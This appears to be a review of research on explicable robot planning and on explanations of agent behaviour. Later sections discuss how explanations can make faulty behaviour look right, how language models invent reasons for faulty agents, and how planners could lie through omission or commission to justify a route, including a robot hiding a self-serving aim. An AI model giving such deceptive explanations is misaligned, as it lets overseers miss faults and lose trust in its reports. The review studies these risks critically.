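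For the three routes, this is almost the same calculation as before. If the observer follows the earlier inverse planning rule with β = 1, the divergence for each choice of route equals the extra cost the observer sees plus a small constant. The new formula also compares outcomes, so it penalises the direct route for a possible fall, which would surprise the observer, but this makes little difference. If the observer thinks the chance of a fall is one in a thousand, the divergence is about 0.4 for the direct route and 6 for the detour.

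To learn p_H directly, the program would have to find out both how the observer thinks the world works and what they want the agent to do. Gong and Zhang avoid this by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which is more expected. The program then fits a *surrogate reward*, a number for each situation and action, so that

P(clip 1 is more expected) = exp(U₁) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂)]

where U₁ and U₂ are the clips' total surrogate rewards. The agent learns its policy from its real reward plus λ times the surrogate reward, with a further term that favours randomness.

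### Tests of Explicable Policy Search

Gong and Zhang first tested the method on four simulated maps with artificial observers:

| Observer's false belief | What the agent did | Average reward | Average reward if it ignored the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is more likely to fall into a pit when close to it (two maps) | Kept away from the pit | 95.5 and 94.1 | 97.5 and 95.7 |
| It handles sand well, when it actually gets stuck | Avoided the sand | 96.8 | 94.5 |
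| Sand is the better route, when it is actually slower | Crossed the sand | 92.4 | 93.3 |

The agent conformed to expectations when doing so reduced its reward by 1–2%, and did not conform when doing so would have been disastrous. Gong and Zhang tuned the weight λ by hand, so the results show that a suitable value exists for each map but not that a designer would find it in advance.

Whether the observer overestimates or underestimates a danger also matters. On the two pit maps, the observer overestimated a danger, so conforming only made the agent too cautious. The delivery robot's observer underestimates a danger, so conforming is much riskier.

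A second test examined this riskier kind of mistake. In a driving simulation, the car in front braked suddenly on a sleety road. Twelve of the 14 valid participants who provided training data expected the agent's car to slow down effectively, although they knew about the sleet. An agent trained only on the reward changed lanes at once. An agent trained only on people's expectations braked in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. The Explicable Policy Search agent braked first and then changed lanes.

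Eleven new participants rated the three behaviours from 1 to 10. The compromise averaged 7.6, braking alone 5.9 and steering at once 5.0. The ratings differed significantly overall, but with so few raters the individual comparisons are uncertain. The ratings show no sign that people marked down the dangerous braking compared with immediate steering, so approval from observers is poor evidence that conforming is safe.

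### Limits on what the agent gives up

Designers can also set a limit on the loss instead of a weight. In *Safe Explicable Planning*, Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023) look for the policy that scores best in the observer's model, provided its reward in the agent's own model is at least a fraction δ of the best possible. This condition must hold from every state, so it also applies partway through a plan.

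The right value of δ is hard to judge. Suppose a successful delivery is worth 100, which gives the direct, middle and detour routes rewards of 86, 89 and 90. With δ at 0.98, the minimum is 88.2 and the robot takes the middle route. With δ at 0.95, the minimum is 85.5 and it takes the direct route past the stairs. If a delivery were worth 1,000, even a δ of 0.98 would allow the direct route, although the stairs would be just as dangerous.

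The limit also applies to average reward, so it can allow a rare but serious accident. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) sets separate limits on safety and on lost performance for agents that learn. In the corridor, a 5% limit on the chance of a fall would rule out the direct route, however much a delivery was worth. But such limits hold on average and can't guarantee that any one trip will be safe.

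In a physical demonstration of the 2023 method, a user expected a robot to put a napkin beside her plate, not realising that a vase of water restricted its arm. The safe plan that took the least work left the napkin further away, next to the vase. With δ at 0.85, the robot drove its base closer to her and put the napkin beside the plate. With δ at 0.80, it moved the vase first. In both cases, the robot met her expectation by doing extra work, without risking a spill. The delivery robot can't do this, because the route the observer expects is dangerous. Hanni and colleagues tested their planner in simulations and on this robot but didn't ask people to judge the resulting behaviour.

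### Conforming a little and explaining a little

A robot doesn't have to choose between conforming completely and explaining everything. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, describe a planner called MEGA that chooses the plan and its explanation together. It minimises

|E| + α × [C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R)]

where |E| is the number of updates in the explanation. After these updates, the plan has to be optimal in the observer's model. A higher α makes extra plan cost count for more, so the robot conforms less and explains more.

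Suppose the delivery robot has to correct the cost of each route separately. It then has three sensible options:

| What the robot does | Updates | Extra cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the direct route without explaining | 0 | 4 | 4α |
| Corrects the direct route's cost and takes the middle route | 1 | 1 | 1 + α |
| Corrects both costs and takes the detour | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The robot conforms fully if α is below one third, mixes the two approaches if α is between one third and 1, and explains its detour if α is above 1. The mixed option takes little effort, but the observer still doesn't know that the middle route carries a 3% risk.

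Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrate the planner on a rescue robot whose commander expects it to use a path that rubble now blocks. If the robot takes its best route, it has to report three changes to the map. It can instead clear rubble from another passage, which takes more work but leaves only one change to report, the blocked path. Because the expected route is impossible, even the most explicable plan needs some explanation, and a planner that could only conform to expectations could not provide one.

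*Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) includes explanations in the plan as actions with their own costs. It also distinguishes an observer who only expects the plan to work from one who expects it to be the best available. Satisfying the second observer can take more explanation, because they may need to hear why the robot rejected a route that looks shorter.

### Making a robot look competent

Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*, changed a robot's behaviour according to how competent it looked. They used data from 60 people who had followed a robot through a warehouse in virtual reality and rated its competence. Their program works in three steps:

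1. It predicts the rating from the robot's movement over the past eight seconds, including whether it is turning towards its goal and getting closer to it.
2. If it predicts a low rating, it looks for the smallest change in movement that should give at least a 90% chance of a high one.
3. It ignores patterns of movement that appear too rarely in the data.

The researchers then recruited 80 people online, in two groups of 40. Each group watched top-down videos of ten scenarios, once with the robot's original behaviour and once with the generated behaviour, and rated from 1 to 5 how competent the person following the robot would think it was.

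| Scenarios | Original behaviour | Generated behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The program had correctly predicted a low rating | 1.96 | 3.59 |
| The program had wrongly predicted a low rating | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. The first was about 1.6 points and the second about 0.7. Diehl and colleagues report them as 83% and 27%, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1.

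The study shows that a program can find movements that people think look competent, but not that these movements are better. The model left out walls and pedestrians, and in one of the 20 scenarios the new path led towards a wall. The people and other agents in the videos repeated their original movements, so they couldn't react to the robot's new behaviour. The program generally favoured movement straight towards the goal. In the corridor, it would probably identify the first three moves of the detour as incompetent and might recommend heading for the stairs, because its model can't represent the danger.

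### When to conform and when to explain

Conforming makes most sense in brief encounters where it takes little extra effort. A passer-by may have no time to listen to an explanation and may never see the robot again. Conforming takes extra effort on every trip, whereas an explanation may be needed only once. If explaining the stairs takes as much effort as 20 extra moves, the robot makes up for that effort after five trips compared with taking the direct route, or after 20 compared with the middle route. This assumes that the observer believes and remembers the explanation.

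The driving and warehouse studies give some support for conforming in brief encounters, since strangers who watched short clips preferred behaviour that partly met expectations or looked purposeful. But neither study included a robot that took its best route and explained why, so they don't show that such behaviour works better than an explanation.

The evidence for explaining in repeated work is also indirect, because none of these studies followed people who worked with the same robot for weeks. Experiential Explanations helped people with later predictions in the MiniGrid study, but participants in the strategy game studied by Anderson and colleagues did not improve. An explanation seems more likely to save effort later if it gives people a fact they can reuse, such as which shapes or stairs are dangerous.

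Chakraborti and colleagues suggest combining explanation and conformity over time. After a software update, a robot could explain a few of its new manoeuvres and keep to its old behaviour for everything else, even where this is less efficient. People would gradually learn what it can do. If the robot only conformed, they would be completely surprised the first time it had to depart from its old behaviour.

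The evidence against conforming is stronger when conforming is dangerous. The driving agent that learned only from expectations came close to a collision, and on the map where the agent got stuck in sand, following expectations alone earned an average reward of −51. But avoiding the danger doesn't by itself correct the belief behind people's expectations. The driving participants already knew about the sleet and still expected the brakes to work, so an agent that only mentioned the weather would probably not have changed their minds. It would have to tell them that braking takes much longer on sleet.

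Sometimes the best solution is to change the surroundings. Sreedharan and colleagues list designing the environment as one way to make behaviour explicable. If there were a gate across the stairs, for example, the robot could do what the observer expects without taking a risk or explaining anything.

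## Can an explanation make faulty behaviour look right?

Surprise is also how people notice faults. Somebody who sees the delivery robot drive away from its goal may stop it, look at its map or call an engineer, and is sometimes right to do so. A successful explanation removes the surprise and, with it, the reason to check. The observer loses nothing if the detour is correct. But a robot whose engineer typed in the wrong penalty for a fall takes the same detour, and so does one that goes that way only to pass the charging point. If either robot gives dangerous stairs as the reason, the observer stops worrying about a robot that needs repair.

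Suppose a fault causes 20 of every 100 detours that puzzle people, and the robot mentions the stairs every time, whether or not it is faulty. Hearing the explanation then doesn't help a listener tell when a fault caused the detour, so they should still put the chance of a fault at 20%. But a listener who thinks a working robot is nine times as likely as a faulty one to give this explanation will put the chance below 3%.

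### What makes an explanation checkable

People can use an explanation to tell a correct detour from a fault only if it includes something that a faulty robot would get wrong, and what it needs to include depends on the fault.

An explanation that includes figures exposes wrong penalties and wrong facts. An engineer can check little in "The stairs are dangerous." If the robot instead says "I fall there one time in ten, and a fall is as bad as 100 extra moves", an engineer who meant to type 10 rather than 100 will recognise the mistake. Anyone with a record of past trips can also test the fall rate, since a robot that fell one time in ten would have only about a 4% chance of passing the stairs 30 times without a fall.

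A robot's explanation that its detour carries no risk can be true even if the robot never properly evaluated the route the user expected. Comparing the detour with that route, the foil, exposes the fault. In the shelf test by Brandão and colleagues, the motion planner had overlooked a reasonable route, and this was discovered only because the program had to search for the route the user expected.

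Neither of these would catch the robot that takes the detour to pass the charging point, because everything in its explanation about the stairs may be true. The explanation needs to include a prediction that could fail. If the robot avoids the stairs only because of falls, it should take the direct route once somebody puts a gate across them. A robot that takes the detour to recharge will still take it, so one trip can refute its explanation. The same prediction would not reveal the mistyped penalty, because the robot with that fault would also take the direct route once the gate was closed.

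### Explanations of wrong outputs

People also have to use the opportunity to check. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to score how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk, from 0 to 100%, after seeing each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate, meaning close to the average judgment of six graduate students in a pilot study, and three were 40% too low.

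Half of the participants also saw a bar chart for each score, showing how much five features, such as work experience and English skills, had counted for or against the applicant. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One applicant had an above-average final grade and spoke fluent English, yet the chart showed both counting against them. The researchers intended this as a clue that something was wrong, which anyone could see by comparing the chart with the CV.

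| Average response | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the score was (1–5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1–5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Perceived competence of the algorithm (1–5) | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Gap between the participant's score and the algorithm's | 14.7 points | 26.9 points |

People noticed the errors to some extent, and they seem to have trusted the algorithm less because the scores surprised them. *Expectation violation*, meaning how unexpected people found a score, fully mediated the effect of accuracy on trust and perceived competence. Once the analysis accounted for how unexpected a score was, its accuracy made no further difference to either. Expectation violation explained only part of what people did, about 5 of the 12 points by which the gap grew when the scores were wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues suspect that people also moved their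 own scores towards the number on the screen, whether or not it surprised them.

This analysis can't prove that surprise caused the distrust. Participants rated both at the same time, and someone who already distrusted the algorithm might have been more likely to call its scores unexpected. The researchers also decided to focus the analysis on surprise only while writing the paper, after registering a different plan.

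Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that the charts would make wrong scores more surprising, but found no such effect. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw none, while the charts made no significant difference for accurate scores. The effect was small, as seeing the charts explained only about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the wrong scores. It also comes from an exploratory analysis, although the researchers had noted in advance that explanations might persuade people without informing them. They cite four earlier studies in which explanations made people more inclined to accept wrong recommendations.

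The charts raised people's ratings of how well they understood the algorithm from 2.6 to 3.0 out of 5, but hardly changed their reported trust. Measuring trust by questionnaire alone would not have revealed the charts' effect on decisions. The researchers suggest that people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy, or may stop checking once they feel they understand it. The study tested neither idea, but participants had little time to compare charts with CVs, since they finished the whole study, including six CVs and the questionnaires, in under 13 minutes on average.

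Unlike the delivery robot, this algorithm gave single scores to people who made the final decision, and did not act over time. More importantly, the study tested only outputs that were worse than people expected. It included no scores that looked wrong but were right, so surprise was a fairly good reason for doubt. If the robot took a correct detour, an explanation that made people less inclined to overrule it would be useful. The study shows that a checkable explanation can still mislead people, but it didn't measure how often explanations help when surprising behaviour is correct.

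### Excuses for a robot's failure

A robot that has visibly failed can also improve people's opinion of it by giving a reason. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with videos of two robots. Furhat is a stationary robot with a face projected from behind, and Pepper is a humanoid on wheels. In the main study, each of the 415 valid participants saw only one of the robots.

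Participants first watched the robot work in a restaurant, where it made either no mistakes or several, which gave them high or low expectations. They then watched it fail three times in a museum. Both robots looked away from the person they were addressing and talked over someone. Furhat's speech also became garbled, and Pepper dropped an object. In half the videos, the robot apologised after each failure and gave the cause in one sentence.

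People thought Furhat was better at perceiving and interpreting its surroundings when it explained its failures, whatever they had expected beforehand. Those with low expectations were more satisfied with the explanations (3.56 out of 5, against 3.25) and found the robot more expressive. Neither expectations nor explanations made a significant difference for Pepper.

The robot's body may explain the difference, but the failures also differed, and Yadollahi and colleagues note that a one-sentence apology may not make up for a dropped object. Even for Furhat, the evidence is mixed. An overall test of perception ratings found no significant difference across the four groups, and the benefit appeared only in comparisons between pairs of groups.

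The content of the explanations is more worrying. Three of the six blamed the person for standing too far away or speaking too quietly. The researchers had scripted all six, and people's opinion of Furhat improved because of claims they couldn't check, such as that a voice was too quiet or a camera was faulty. The study measured opinions of the robots, not whether people could still recognise a fault, so it doesn't show that the explanations hid anything. But people's opinion of a robot with bad hearing would presumably have improved just as much if it always blamed the speaker.

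### A sensible reason for senseless behaviour

A language model can produce a false explanation without anyone scripting it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the behaviour of a simulated search-and-rescue team. Their later, fuller study of this approach, *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), varied how much information the language model received about the agents. One version received the decision-tree tests that led to an action, another a sample of the agents' past actions, and a third only the current situation.

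Some of the agents were plainly faulty, ignoring rubble and victims and moving through the building in a fixed pattern. The language model's explanations identified this behaviour in 80% of cases with the decision-tree tests, 5% with past actions and none with the current situation alone. Without the tests, the model tended to explain the agents' behaviour as if they were dealing with rubble and victims as soon as they found them. These explanations made the faulty behaviour seem sensible and would have wrongly reassured an observer who wanted to know whether the agents were working properly.

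Checking predictions would not always have exposed the mistake. The version with past actions predicted the faulty agents' next move correctly more than half the time, because the agents mostly went north and south, but it never identified why they moved that way. A prediction therefore tests an explanation only if a wrong explanation would predict something else.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 40 people which of two explanations was more helpful for understanding an agent, and collected 1,106 answers. People preferred explanations based on the decision tree to those based on past actions. About half of the explanations based on past actions contained a *hallucination*, an invented fact or false reasoning that the language model presented as true. These hallucinations had no measurable effect on people's preference, although they could see what the agent did afterwards.

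Zhang and colleagues suggest that either people don't find an explanation less helpful when part of it is false, or they don't notice. Either would be a problem for someone trying to spot a fault. The study found no significant difference, but a larger one might. Newer language models may also hallucinate less often, which would reduce the number of false statements but not make readers better at recognising those that remain.

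### Explanations that are false on purpose

An agent can also give a false explanation deliberately, and model reconciliation needs only a small change to allow this. Whether an explanation counts as complete depends only on the observer's updated model. The agent's own model matters only because a separate rule requires every update to bring the observer's model closer to it. Chakraborti and colleagues warned in a 2017 paper that a planner without this rule could deceive people.

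In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati give the example of a rescue robot that has to photograph a swimming pool. The commander's map shows a direct route through a door, but rubble blocks that route further on, so the robot takes a detour. A true explanation has to mention rubble in two places. The robot could instead say that the door doesn't exist, which they call a *lie of omission* because it denies part of the robot's own model. Or it could say that rubble blocks the door itself, which they call a *lie of commission* because it adds something false. Either lie makes the detour look like the best route with one update to the commander's map instead of two.

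In this example the plan is at least correct, but a program that can give false updates doesn't need a correct plan. Chakraborti and Kambhampati define a *persuasion process* that takes only the observer's model and a plan, and looks for any updated model in which the plan is optimal. The delivery robot that takes a detour to pass the charging point could say that both shorter routes are closed. The detour would then be the only way to the room in the observer's model, and the explanation would be complete.

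Finding invented facts requires a much larger search than finding true ones. If two models differ in ten statements, there are 1,024 combinations of true corrections. If each model contains 50 statements and the program may change anything in either, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Denials are easier to find, because they only remove statements. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that a planner will lie in these ways only if somebody programs it to. Language models, however, produced false explanations in the search-and-rescue study without anyone asking for them.

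A robot can deceive people without saying anything false. If it takes the route its commander expects, it doesn't have to explain itself, even though its real aim may be to sit by the pool. Explicable planning checks whether the robot's behaviour matches what the observer expects, but not whether its reasons do.

### Should an agent be allowed to lie?

The argument for permitting some false explanations is that they can have good results. In an emergency, a short false explanation may satisfy a teammate faster than a long true one, and the team may search the building sooner. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the milder example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat healthily. Medicine also has a precedent, since doctors long withheld bad news for the patient's supposed good.

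Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people whether it is acceptable to mislead a teammate, using imagined scenarios from a search-and-rescue mission. In one scenario, much like the pool example, a false report of a blocked door explained a puzzling route. Each participant judged one of three cases: a person misleading a person, a robot misleading a person, or a person misleading a robot. Opinion was divided across all the scenarios, with few people in the middle. Participants found white lies in explanations fairly acceptable, especially lies to robots, which about 60% approved of. Once participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, only lies to robots remained acceptable to them.

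Another question in the study was about an explanation that was true but had played no part in choosing the route. Only 15% objected when one person gave it to another, and support was stronger when a robot gave it. This is understandable, since the listener gains a correct belief about the building. But the explanation is not faithful, because it leaves out what determined the behaviour, so the listener can't learn from it that a robot took the right route for a bad reason. Sreedharan and colleagues mention that such after-the-fact explanations could be called lies, though they reserve the word for statements an agent knows to be false.

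The arguments against lying are mostly about what happens later. A commander who believes that the door doesn't exist may send the next team the wrong way. People who discover one lie will doubt true explanations too, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with placebos, which stop working once patients learn that doctors prescribe them. They also raise the problem of consent, since it is unclear what patients agree to if the doctor hides part of the truth. In one British case, a court found against a surgeon who had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis. In their paper on how agents could lie, Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either leave such behaviour out or get people's consent in advance, and should show that it brings benefits over repeated interactions.

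Some lies may be harmless because everybody expects them. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* describes a negotiation in which both sides misstate the price they would accept, and argues that neither acts unethically because nobody is duped or harmed. Someone who asks a robot why it is going the wrong way, however, wants to know whether to intervene, and a false answer defeats that purpose. A program that is allowed to lie to defend a good plan can also lie to defend a bad one, and the observer can't tell which it is doing. For surprising behaviour, this risk seems to outweigh the benefit of saving a few words.

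A ban on lying would still not solve the whole problem, because a robot with a wrong map can sincerely give a false explanation. *Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes honesty, which depends on what a system believes, from truthfulness, which depends on how the world is. Someone looking for faults needs truthfulness. The paper also proposes a way to recognise a lie without knowing exactly what the speaker believes. Across many slightly different situations, a lie varies with what benefits the speaker and hardly at all with the facts. An engineer could repair the stairs in a simulation, update the delivery robot's map, run it again and ask for its explanation. If the robot still takes the detour and still gives the stairs as the reason, its explanation doesn't depend on whether they are broken.

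### How explanations expose faults

Explanations may also help people to notice and diagnose faults, so none of this means that people would be safer without them. Hunsicker and colleagues based their prediction on earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues, by Wang and Yin, and by Rader and colleagues, which suggested that explanations help people to recognise wrong outputs. Yadollahi and colleagues cite a study by Das and colleagues in which non-experts diagnosing a robot's failure found explanations most useful when they described the context and the robot's previous actions.

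Some methods for explaining agents have exposed real faults. Examples are the belief map of the overcautious blackjack agent, the reward bars in the strategy game studied by Anderson and colleagues, and the decision-tree tests that revealed the faulty search-and-rescue agents.

In each of these cases, the explanation drew on the agent's own values or a close imitation of its policy, and it showed something that a person could recognise as wrong. But an explanation like this isn't enough by itself. Most people who saw the reward bars still missed the agent's exaggerated penalty for harming allies, and participants in the ACTER study could rarely say how to correct a crash.

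People may also need a reason to look closely. In the second search-and-rescue study by Chakraborti and colleagues, the participants who mostly saw through incomplete explanations stood to lose points if they misjudged the plan. Hunsicker and colleagues similarly recommend that designers get people to think harder about a system's outputs, and that explanations indicate how reliable each output is. For the delivery robot, that could mean stating how many trips its estimate of one fall in ten is based on. If it was based on only ten trips, the caretaker, who has used those stairs for years, would have good reason to ask for a new test.
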